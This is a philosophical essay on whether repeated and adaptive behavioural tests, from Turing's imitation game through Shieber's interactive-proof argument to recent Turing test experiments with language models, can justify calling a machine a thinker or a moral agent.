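# Can behavioural tests show that a machine is a moral agent?

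## What are behavioural tests of machines meant to show?

A behavioural test assesses a machine only by what it says or does, not by how it works inside or how it was built. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine and a human by text and tries to tell which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed the Moral Turing Test, a version confined to moral questions and conduct.

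The literature on these tests raises two questions about a machine that passes many varied tests, with the judge choosing each new question in the light of earlier answers. The first is whether those passes together justify saying that the machine thinks. The second is whether they could also justify calling it a moral agent or holding it responsible for what it does. A yes to the second would follow from a yes to the first if morality were just one more topic on which to examine the machine. Whether it does follow depends on what "thinks", "moral agent" and "responsible" mean, and on what passing a test could prove.

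### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and must decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. They type their answers so that the interrogator can't judge by their voices. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man, and most people now use the name "Turing test" for a contest between a machine and a human being of either sex.

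Communicating by text separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, since Turing saw no reason to penalise a machine for its appearance. The interrogator can raise almost any subject, and the machine is allowed to bluff. An instant, correct answer to a hard sum would reveal that it was a machine. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621, which is wrong by a hundred.

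Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that, with five minutes to ask questions, an average interrogator would pick out the machine correctly in at most 70 per cent of games. The machine would therefore fool such an interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the interrogator were guessing. Turing never stipulated how long a game should last or how many games a machine should play, as Proudfoot (2024) points out in *The Turing Test*, but some later writers have read his figures as a pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the test from the forecast, because an experimenter can change the length of the conversation and the rate of correct identification, and the test might be a good one even if Turing got the date badly wrong.

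Turing and Braithwaite (1952), in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, revisited the test on BBC radio with the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In this version, a jury replaces the single interrogator, and each juror questions one hidden player, who may be the machine or a man. To pass, the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury. A juror afraid of looking foolish could simply call every player a machine, so Turing proposed that each jury judge "quite a number of times" and sometimes face a real man. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, sees the paired contest of 1950 and the mixed series of 1952 as two ways to make the judge's choice a real one.

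The jurors may ask anything. Turing added that their questions need not really be questions, any more than a barrister's are, and he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", according to *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Proudfoot's account of the broadcast in IEEE Spectrum. He expected that a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance with no questions barred. That is a much harder test than five minutes with an average interrogator, which may be why the two forecasts differ so much.

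### Thought, moral agency and responsibility

Turing told his fellow panellists, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking." Proudfoot takes his test to concern thinking in the everyday sense, as when a teacher says that a pupil thought about the problem instead of guessing. Philosophers who write about the test use "thought", "intelligence" and "mind" interchangeably, and for most purposes the choice makes little difference. Consciousness, in the sense of felt experience, is different. Turing granted that there is something mysterious about it, but he did not believe that the mystery had to be solved before answering his question.

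An example helps to keep the moral terms apart. Suppose a flowerpot falls from a windowsill and injures a passer-by. A storm may have blown it off, an infant may have pushed it, or an adult may have pushed it out of spite. In all three cases, the injury is the same and something caused it.

The adult is a moral agent, meaning something that can act rightly or wrongly in its own right, and not merely cause good or harm. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, similarly defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action", meaning roughly an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. Semler also warns that some philosophers use the phrase for whatever has moral obligations, and others for whatever acts competently in moral matters. Something can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. Neither the storm nor the infant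 is a moral agent on any of these definitions.

The adult is also morally responsible for the injury, which means that praise, blame or a demand for justification would be a fitting response to what the adult did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome, since young children cause many outcomes for which nobody could properly blame them. It also requires more than being a moral agent. In the encyclopedia's example, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion, with no reason to expect one. That person is still a moral agent, but may well not be to blame for the explosion.

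The infant also differs from the storm because people can wrong it, for instance by hitting it. Anything that people can wrong is a moral patient. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes such a thing as having moral status, which means that it matters morally for its own sake. The adult is both a moral patient and a moral agent, while animals, on many views, are only patients. It is less clear whether anything could be an agent without being a patient. Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, thinks not, unless one uses "moral agency" in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations that feel nothing. So a test that showed a machine to be a moral agent would not by itself settle whether we can wrong it, nor would evidence that we can wrong it show that it is an agent.

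Even ample evidence that a machine thinks may not show that it is a moral agent. Semler observes that toddlers can act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Yet toddlers presumably think.

### Three claims that a pass might support

People who say that a machine "passed" a behavioural test often don't say what they want to conclude from it. They could draw at least three conclusions, and each needs a different defence.

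The boldest is a constitutive claim: passing, or being able to pass, is what thinking consists in. Shieber has a good comparison for it. Suppose that Pietro has chatted with you for an hour in perfect Italian, and a friend remarks that he isn't really fluent, he is just faking it. The remark is silly, because speaking like that is what fluency is. Now suppose that Peter has been coughing and staying in bed, and the friend says that he isn't really ill. That could easily be true, since an illness has a hidden cause, a germ, which the symptoms may or may not indicate. Someone who makes the constitutive claim holds that thought is like fluency. The parallel claim about morality would be that a moral agent just is something that reliably talks and behaves as moral agents do. (Proudfoot finds a subtler idea in Turing, on which a machine's thinking depends partly on how we respond to it.)

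A more modest claim is that passing the test is evidence, perhaps strong evidence, that the machine thinks, though further evidence could overturn that conclusion. If the judges learned that a person in a back room had typed the machine's replies, they would rightly withdraw their verdict. Turing's comparison with an oral examination suits this claim well. Jefferson had said that he would not credit a machine with thought until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. In reply, Turing imagined an examiner asking the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as the summer's day in its opening line. The author answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the author objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the author replies that the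 phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing noted that examiners use this method to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The method is effective because each follow-up question depends on the answer before it.

The remaining claim is that passing a test entitles us to treat the machine as a thinker, whatever is going on inside it. A court similarly treats a defendant as innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise, whether or not the judge privately believes it. Turing came close to this claim when he remarked that nobody can check from the inside whether other people think, and that instead of arguing about it we keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He saw no good reason to hold a machine to a stricter standard. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends a similar claim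 about moral status, called "ethical behaviourism". It holds that robots can have significant moral status if they behave in roughly the same way as other things that have it, because behaviour is all we have to go on in anyone's case. Danaher's thesis is about moral patients. Extending it to moral agents would need a separate argument, because we could owe a machine consideration without being justified in blaming it.

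An objection can refute one of these claims and hardly affect another. The standard example is an imaginary machine that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described in 1956 and the philosopher Ned Block made famous in 1981. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply to everything an interrogator could type at any point in any conversation of up to an hour, and the machine looks up each reply and prints it. It would pass any one-hour test, yet it doesn't seem to think. If it doesn't, then thinking cannot consist in passing the test, because a machine could conceivably pass without thinking. A defender of the constitutive claim could insist that the machine does think in its own way, but few people find that attractive.

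The evidential claim survives because nobody could build such a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Drew McDermott's calculation that a table covering a conversation of fifty exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, whereas physicists put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10^80. A judge who meets a machine that passes can therefore be sure that it is not using such a table. Passing can still be good evidence of thinking, just as smoke is good evidence of fire even though one can imagine smoke without fire. Jack Copeland, who introduced a 2004 reprint of Turing's essay, argues that the imaginary machine counts only against someone who offers the test as a definition, whereas Turing offered it as a criterion meant to hold in the actual world. Turing also accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail the test, which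 would be impossible if thinking and passing were the same thing. Copeland seems right, and the constitutive claim is probably one that Turing's readers have attributed to him.

But the defence works only because the table is impossible to build. It doesn't work against an unthinking machine that somebody could build, as the encyclopedia's entry concedes.

### What language models are and how they learn

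Nearly all the machines that people now test this way are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. To write a reply, the program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The calculation depends on adjustable numbers, billions of them in the larger models. Training is the process of setting those numbers.

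Developers start with a very large body of text, most of it written by people, including books, news, encyclopedias and arguments on internet forums. The training procedure has the model predict the next word in a passage, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the word that came next more probable. After very many of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text much as a person might, including an argument about whether it was wrong to break a promise. At this stage, it will continue a bigoted rant as fluently as it will a sermon.

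The next stage is training on human approval. People compare different replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a separate scoring program that predicts what people will like, then adjust the language model until its replies get higher scores. Some developers let another model do part of the judging, using principles that people wrote, and most now add practice on mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. But how a chatbot discusses right and wrong still depends a great deal on what people approved of.

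This history suggests a rival explanation of why a machine passes, one that does not credit it with the property in question. If training rewards text that reads as though a person wrote it, we should expect such text whether or not thinking produced it. Unlike the giant table, language models exist, so we cannot dismiss this explanation as physically impossible.

The explanation may still be incorrect or incomplete. Predicting what a thoughtful person would say about an unfamiliar dilemma may require something that deserves to be called reasoning. Children also learn to talk about right and wrong by copying adults and responding to their approval, and we still usually regard them as moral agents when they grow up. Still, the worry is more pressing for moral agency than for thought, because raters who prefer conscientious-sounding replies reward the model for sounding conscientious. A model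 might earn that reward because it responds to moral reasons, or because it has only learned what such responses look like to raters.

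## How do repeated and adaptive tests build a case that a machine thinks?

A machine can pass a single test for reasons unrelated to thinking, such as luck. If the judge in Turing's paired game learns nothing from the conversation and tosses a coin, the machine will escape detection half the time, however badly it talks. Luck can also help against a judge who is trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Selmer Bringsjord's argument that an unintelligent machine might well get through even a moderately long session with fairly expert people by chance.

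A machine may also pass a test because the judge is easy to fool. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychiatrist. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, explains that the program looks for key words, which Weizenbaum had ranked. If you type that your father is afraid of everybody, "father" outranks "everybody", so the program gives one of its stock replies about fathers, perhaps asking what else comes to mind when you think of yours. It also swaps "you" and "I", and it stores sentences containing "my" to return to when it has no better reply. All this takes about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program privately. Block adds that the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

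So a pass is worth something only to the extent that a machine that doesn't think would probably have failed. The natural remedy is to test the machine again, at greater length, with different judges and harder questions. That is the idea behind the cumulative argument, which holds that many varied passes together justify an attribution that no single pass would. (To make an attribution is to say, or treat it as true, that something has a property such as thought.)

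### What kind of evidence a pass is

The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that passing the Turing test is inductive evidence that a machine thinks, meaning that it supports this conclusion without guaranteeing it. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000), in *Turing Test: 50 Years Later*, set out Moor's two reasons for considering this evidence good. First, a judge can use conversation to examine, directly or indirectly, nearly every activity that we would count as a sign of thinking. Second, the test is severe, because a machine can't pass it by being skilled at only one activity, however complex.

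Critics had complained that the test ignores what goes on inside the machine. Moor distinguished two versions of this complaint. The first is that facts about the inside could change our minds after a machine had passed. Moor agreed but did not consider this an objection, since any inductive conclusion is open to revision. The second is that we need such facts before we may draw any conclusion at all, which Moor thought nobody had shown. In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, Moor (2001) still defended the test as an inductive one and rejected the common reading of it as an operational definition, which would make "intelligent" mean passing the test.

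Douglas Stalker replied to Moor in 1978 that "inductive" was the wrong word. When we say that other people think, we are explaining what they do, and Moor was offering the same explanation for what a computer does. Stalker objected that Moor hadn't shown this explanation to be better than its competitors. He proposed one that mentions no mental states, in which the computer's physical structure, program and surroundings together account for every word it prints. He accepted that explanations in terms of thinking work for people, but held that computers differ from people in ways that make the mechanical explanation better for them.

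Moor answered in the same year that different explanations can be compatible. We can explain a computer's behaviour in terms of physics, electronic circuits, programs or abstract automata, and all of these may be correct. An explanation in terms of thinking could also be correct, and could be the most convenient, because the alternative might involve "thousands of computer instructions or millions of changes in circuit states".

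Moor's answer works against Stalker's explanation as Stalker stated it. A mathematician may have worked out a proof even if we can fully describe the neurons that fired in the process. Finding that the mathematician copied the proof from a sheet of paper would undermine that claim, although copying is no more mechanical an explanation. So a sceptic has to describe a particular procedure that would let the machine pass the tests without thinking, and "it is running a program" doesn't describe one. Stalker was right, however, that the case for thought depends on an inference to the best explanation. As Shieber points out, induction takes us from a sample of sensible replies to a general capacity for giving them. To get from that capacity to thought, we also need to claim that thought is the best explanation of it. Shieber doubts that anyone can rank "it is intelligent" against "it is looking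 up the replies in a table" without assuming the answer.

### How passes add up

A worked example shows how much repeated tests can strengthen the case that a machine thinks when the rival explanation is weak. Each test is a long conversation, after which a judge decides whether the machine's replies were up to the standard of an ordinary person. (The paired game would complicate the calculation, because a judge who can't tell the players apart will still pick out the machine half the time.) We start with a 1 per cent probability that the machine thinks, or odds of 1 to 99. We also assume that a thinking machine always passes, while an unthinking one passes one test in three.

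A machine that thinks is then three times as likely to pass as one that doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, we multiply the odds that the machine thinks by this ratio each time it passes. After *n* passes, the odds are 3^*n* to 99.

| Passes in a row | Odds that the machine thinks | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
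| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 99 | 99.8% |

One pass barely changes anything, but ten equally strong passes nearly settle the matter. The starting point matters less than one might expect, since someone who began at one in a million, a probability ten thousand times lower, would still reach about 83 per cent after fourteen passes. The exception is someone who begins at zero. Shieber notes that a person who believes there is a conclusive argument against machine thought, as the philosopher John Searle does, has no reason to be moved by any amount of this evidence.

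A thinker would sometimes fail the test, since people have bad days and judges make mistakes. If we assumed that a thinker always passes, a single failure would prove that the machine doesn't think. If we assume instead that a thinker passes nine times in ten, each pass multiplies the odds that the machine thinks by 2.7, and each failure multiplies them by 0.15. Ten straight passes would then raise the probability that it thinks to 99.5 per cent, and nine passes with one failure would raise it to 92 per cent. The argument can therefore withstand an occasional failure, since about two more passes offset each one.

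The example also assumes that the tests are independent, so that if the machine doesn't think, passing the first nine tests makes it no more likely to pass the tenth. This assumption is easy to violate. If ten judges work from the same list of questions, and the programmers have seen the list, the machine will pass all ten tests or none. The ten passes then provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability should stay at about 3 per cent. Judges who share a blind spot cause a milder version of the same problem. And if some unthinking machine would pass as reliably as a thinker, the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is one, and repeating the test cannot distinguish them.

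### Aunt Bertha's replies

The imaginary look-up machine, which stores a reply to anything a judge could type in an hour, is one such rival. It finds each reply by matching the whole conversation so far, so its replies always take account of what was said earlier. Block suggests that the programmers might make the replies consistent by storing those his Aunt Bertha would give.

Block writes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and stored it. In the same way, somebody has already had every other thought that the look-up machine seems to express. But Block thinks a computer with general methods for learning and solving problems would be using its own intelligence, just as we use ours even though our parents did much to shape it.

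Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The look-up machine has this capacity, at least for an hour, so no one can dismiss its success as luck. Block didn't think it mattered that an hour's test would require something like 10^1500 stored conversations, because one conceivable exception is enough to refute a logical guarantee. He also rejected the suggestion that judges should leave the length of the test open so that programmers couldn't prepare for it. He replied that people couldn't pass a test that lasted five hundred years either, and we don't conclude that they are unintelligent.

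Not everyone accepts the example. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. But most people who accept that the machine is possible share Block's reaction, and simpler cases prompt the same one. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) describes a chess machine that stores the best move for each of the 10^40 legal positions and so would play perfectly without thinking about chess.

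The look-up machine is a problem for the cumulative argument because further testing within the hour does nothing to expose it, so we have to dismiss it on other grounds. Pruss suggests a rule limiting the machine's memory to within an order of magnitude of a human being's. This would certainly exclude the look-up machine, but the judges would then need to know something about the inside of the machine they are testing, and the test would no longer be purely behavioural. Shieber tried to show that the conversation itself can exclude the look-up machine.

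### Shieber's answer: proof by questioning

Shieber grants Block's logical point, then asks how far we would have to relax our standard of proof before the example stopped mattering. His model is the interactive proof, which the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier gives a prover randomly chosen challenges, rather than checking a written argument as in an ordinary proof. The verifier becomes convinced because the prover would be very unlikely to meet all the challenges by luck.

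Suppose Peter claims that two enormous networks of points and lines have different structures. Victoria can't check this herself because comparing them would take her too long. She secretly picks one of the two, shuffles the labels on its points and asks Peter which network it came from. If the structures differ, Peter can work out the answer, since he has as much computing power as he needs. If they are the same, the shuffled copy matches both, and he can only guess. He would guess right ten times in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and twenty times in a row about once in a million. By repeating the test, Victoria can make the remaining doubt as small as she likes, though never zero. Shieber thinks interactive proofs like this one are the right comparison for the Turing test, though he doesn't claim that the test is one in the strict mathematical sense.

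The next step is to infer from the machine's answers how it would have handled questions the judge didn't ask. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red and partly black. If 75 darts out of 100 land on red, you can be fairly sure that more than half of the board is red, though you have hit very little of it. Each point on the board stands for a possible course of questioning, and it is red if the machine would respond sensibly. Shieber says that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if at least half of the board is red. He doesn't require all of it to be red, because people wouldn't respond sensibly to every course of questioning either.

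How often would a machine without this capacity look as though it had it? Shieber sets the pass mark at 75 per cent. If the judge chooses *k* courses of questioning at random, and the machine would in fact respond sensibly to fewer than half of all the possible ones, then the probability that it scores above the pass mark is less than

exp(−*k*/16),

where exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The 16 comes from a standard result in probability, the Chernoff bound. For a pass mark *s* and a threshold *t*, the exponent is −*k*(*s* − *t*)²/2(1 − *t*), and putting 0.75 and 0.5 into this gives −*k*/16. A stricter threshold makes the work longer but doesn't change its character. If we required sensible responses to 80 per cent of the board and set the pass mark at 90, the exponent would be −*k*/40, so we would need two and a half times as many tests for the same assurance.

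With 100 tests, the bound is about 1 in 500. With 300 it is about 1 in 140 million, and with 1,000 about 1 in 10^27. Shieber's paper gives 1 in 10^10 for 300 tests, which is smaller than his formula allows. This error doesn't weaken his argument, because the formula is very conservative. A machine that would respond sensibly to exactly half of the board has about 1 chance in 3.5 million of getting 75 or more right out of 100, far below the bound of about 1 in 500.

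These figures give the probability that a machine without the capacity would pass. To find the probability that a machine that has passed lacks the capacity, we also need a starting probability, as in the earlier example. If we start with a 1 per cent probability that the machine has the capacity, and use the cautious figure of 1 in 500 for 100 tests, a pass raises that probability to about 84 per cent. With 300 tests, the odds that it has the capacity exceed a million to one. Shieber writes as though the error rate settled the matter directly, which makes little difference with several hundred tests but matters with a few dozen.

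### Why the universe is too small for Aunt Bertha

Sampling eliminates machines that pass by luck, such as one that types at random, but not the look-up machine, which has the general capacity to pass. Shieber addresses that machine by considering how much it would have to store.

A machine could answer the judge's actual questions with very little storage, using a list of those questions and their answers that grows in proportion to the length of the test. But the sampling argument shows that the machine could also have dealt with at least half of the questions the judge never asked, and the number of those grows exponentially. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of possible conversations. A conversation of *n* characters could go in about 2^*n* ways, and a machine that relied on stored replies would need a place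 for each of them. Storing only half of them would still take about as much space as storing every conversation one character shorter.

Shieber then estimates how much information the universe could hold. He supposes that every cube with sides of about 10^−35 metres could store one bit. According to current physics, trying to store anything at a smaller scale would create a black hole. The part of the universe that could affect us has a volume of less than 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold at most about 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200 to be safe. Since 10^200 is about 2^670, a look-up machine the size of the universe would run out of room after a conversation of about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say.

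The result depends little on the physics. If Shieber had underestimated the capacity of the universe by a thousand orders of magnitude, the machine would still run out after about 4,000 characters, which two people can exchange in under five minutes. Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the tapes could fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber replies that, on the best current theory, the information in a region can't exceed a limit set by its surface area, however finely one divides the matter inside. This limit reduces the estimate for the universe to about 10^120 bits, enough for a conversation of about 400 characters.

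Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, repeated the calculation more carefully. He replaced "less than a minute" with 36.6 seconds, which would rise only to 37.2 if the universe were ten times as large. But a machine the size of the universe would be useless in conversation, because signals would take billions of years to cross it. Once Shieber allowed for the speed of light, the longest test that any look-up machine could pass fell to about 27 seconds. For a machine a mile in radius that stored a terabit in each cubic centimetre, which is still extravagant, it fell to 5.6 seconds. He wrote in a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, that a test of a few seconds "is no Turing Test at all".

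Shieber's calculation seems to answer completely the worry that a judge might meet a pure look-up machine. It is a much less complete answer to Block, who had also described a hybrid with a smaller store of conversations and "a bag of tricks" of the kind that Weizenbaum used. The hybrid would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and blather. Block admitted that the tricks would only postpone the explosion in storage, but he thought they might postpone it for long enough. Shieber's calculation covers only machines that store all of their replies, so it doesn't limit what a machine could do by storing some replies and computing others.

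### Letting the answers choose the questions

Shieber's bound assumes that the judge picks courses of questioning randomly and independently. A competent judge instead follows up on suspicious answers, as a barrister who gets an evasive answer about Tuesday night asks more about Tuesday night. Shieber observes in a footnote that judges in repeated Turing tests are likely to build each new test on what they noticed in earlier ones, and that in theory this can make errors dramatically rarer, though he doesn't calculate by how much.

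Suppose a machine would respond sensibly to 95 per cent of what a judge could ask, and its failures all lie in one area, such as keeping track of who knows what in a story. A judge who asks twenty questions at random has a 36 per cent chance of missing that area entirely. An adaptive judge may notice that a reply about a surprise party was a little vague, and use the next five questions to ask who knew about the party. On Shieber's definition, this machine does have a general capacity for conversation, since it can respond sensibly to far more than half of the possible questions, and a random sample would correctly show this. The adaptive judge is instead testing whether the machine makes mistakes that someone who understood the conversation wouldn't make.

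The arithmetic of likelihood ratios also applies to adaptive tests. "How are you today?" has a ratio of about one, and is almost useless as a test, because thinkers and non-thinkers handle it equally well. A question that an unthinking machine would handle one time in three has a ratio of three. If the judge uses earlier answers to find questions that such a machine would handle only one time in ten, three passes will raise a probability of 1 per cent to 91 per cent, a higher probability than five passes produced in the original example. Turing's oral examination about the sonnet works in this way.

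The earlier calculation relied on the tests being independent, but we can also multiply the ratios for adaptive tests if we calculate each one in the light of everything that has happened so far. A tenth pass is strong evidence if an unthinking machine *that had passed the first nine* would still be unlikely to pass the tenth. It adds little if such a machine would almost certainly pass, because the first nine have shown that the machine is very good at this sort of test. Variety matters because a machine that passed the first nine by some special means is more likely to fail a tenth test on a new subject, or from a judge with a different background.

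A good series also needs long tests and skilled judges. Long tests leave room for follow-up questions, and the storage argument applies only after about the first half-minute. Skilled judges ask questions with higher ratios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that success in many long games against varied and expert players supports a much stronger claim to intelligence than success in one short game against novices. It suggests that Moor probably thought of a rigorous Turing test as a single event, which would leave him exposed to Bringsjord's objection about luck, whereas enough long games can make a lucky success as improbable as one wishes. It also suggests asking judges how confident they are. A judge who reports being 75 per cent sure which player is the machine gives more information than one who gives only a verdict.

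Letting judges adapt their tests also has risks. A judge charmed by the machine may keep returning to subjects it handles well. And a judge who stops as soon as the score looks good will let through more impostors than Shieber's formula allows, because the formula applies only when the judge fixes the number of tests in advance.

### Why a transcript convinces less than a conversation

An interactive proof convinces only the person who asks the questions. After twenty correct answers, Victoria has good reason to believe Peter, but a friend who sees only the record of their exchange has almost none. The record consists of shuffled networks and correct answers, and Victoria knew the answers because she did the shuffling, so she could have written it without Peter. Even a friend who watched the exchange couldn't be sure that she had chosen at random and hadn't told Peter her choices beforehand.

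Shieber argues that the same is true of Turing tests. Anyone can write a sensible conversation and attribute half of it to a machine. More commonly, a demonstrator keeps to subjects that the program handles well, which computer scientists call a "cooked demo". The transcript may look impressive, but it doesn't show how the program would respond on other subjects. Shieber says that this practice has made many researchers in his field sceptical of published transcripts. The surest way to avoid being misled is to question the machine oneself.

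A reviewer of Shieber's paper pointed out that this argument has limits. Scientists also publish results that their readers haven't checked, and a few of those results are fraudulent. Readers trust published results because other laboratories can repeat the experiments and sometimes expose the fraud. A transcript likewise deserves more weight if the judge had no stake in the outcome and other people can put their own questions to the same machine. It still deserves less weight from a reader than from the judge, who knows how the questions came about.

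Counting passes can mislead in a related way. Block describes a man named Jones who holds his own against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the grandmasters are really playing each other. Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same in two simultaneous Turing tests by sending each judge's remarks to the other. Both judges will find the conversation perfectly human because they are talking to each other. Their two passes provide no evidence about the program, and they would discover this only by comparing notes or by testing it one at a time.

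### What remains unproved

Shieber's full argument has two premises. The first is that a machine that passes enough rounds of a test at least a minute long almost certainly has a general capacity for sensible conversation, without having memorised its replies. The sampling and the storage calculation support this premise. The second is that anything with such a capacity is intelligent. Shieber adapted it from a definition that Block had considered on behalf of his opponents, and does not defend it independently. Further rounds of testing can't support it, because they only confirm the capacity.

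He says he has not demonstrated that the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence. He has shown only that Block's argument against it fails, and he allows that "some other argument might hold".

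## What can a machine's passes leave open, however many there are?

For most of its history, the cumulative argument was about imaginary machines, because no real one had passed a serious Turing test. Language models now pass some versions of the test, so we can examine those passes and ask whether any rival explanation would remain possible no matter how many more there were.

### The record up to late 2026

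In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026, first released in 2025) ran the paired game with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each interrogator chatted with both players at once, on a split screen. Games lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages.

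A language model needs instructions, known as a prompt, before it can play. In their short prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the rules and some recent news. Their longer "persona" prompt added instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included Weizenbaum's ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

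| Machine | Prompt | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Short | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Short | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Short | 21% |

A machine that interrogators couldn't tell from a person would score about 50 per cent. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent, which is significantly higher, so interrogators usually took it for the human and the actual human for the machine. With the short prompt, it scored 36 per cent, which is not significantly better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen reply, correctly, that every program needs instructions of some kind. But whatever ability to think GPT-4.5 has, it had under both prompts, so the difference in scores must reflect how well the persona disguised it.

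The interrogators rarely asked hard questions. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some of those who picked ELIZA as the human did so because they thought it was too rude to be an AI.

To find out whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of exactly 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, Llama 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

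Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models learn from much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. But it passed. At the end, 17 of the 36 judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as the mark of a human 23 times and were right only twice. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but each judge asked only about five questions while also answering another judge's, so the questioning was less searching than the length suggests. With so few games, the true rate of correct decisions could be as high as two in three.

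An experiment in New Zealand had the opposite result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) set no time limit, and their interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, taking about 14 minutes on average. When they ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, interrogators were right in only 16 of 37. They suggest that short time limits may explain why other models have passed. This seems doubtful, since game length had no significant effect on accuracy in their own data, and GPT-5 passed at 15 minutes. They used an older model, and their prompt told it to answer in formal language, which would not have helped it pass for a student.

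A machine that passes a test in text may still fail one in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a spoken test in which no machine was judged human more than 38 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for people speaking English. But Turing kept voices out of his game, and a machine could fail this test because of how it sounds.

None of these experiments used a panel of expert judges. Temtsin and colleagues excluded members of the computer science and philosophy departments, because Turing had wanted jurors who weren't experts on machines. The evidence so far therefore comes mostly from casual conversation, and none of it comes from anything like the long, skilled and varied questioning that the cumulative argument requires.

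### What people have concluded from it

Jones and Bergen interpret their result cautiously, suggesting that the test measures how well a machine matches the interrogator's idea of a person. This would explain how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than the real people. On this view, passing is one piece of evidence about intelligence among others. They also point out that the machine had to do more than seem plausible, because it competed against a real person in every game.

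In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) traces much of the disagreement about language models to a difference between two kinds of judge. A credulous judge has a friendly conversation with the machine, notices nothing wrong and treats it as intelligent. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes for the abilities that intelligence requires. Rapaport thinks that language models satisfy the first kind of judge and fail the second. He lists eighteen things for an incredulous judge to look for, including making plans, revising beliefs, caring about truth and acting without a prompt. He warns that models might already have acquired some of them, and part of the list is now out of date, since people use language models as agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

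Rapaport's position is also in tension with his objection to language models. He holds that a judge should respond only to a machine's output, however it was produced. Yet he grants that language models seem to draw inferences, then objects that they don't use a reasoning module to do so. Nobody could discover that by reading the replies. Rapaport's incredulous judge is relying partly on knowledge of how the machine works, and if the replies are good enough, the judge needs that knowledge to remain incredulous.

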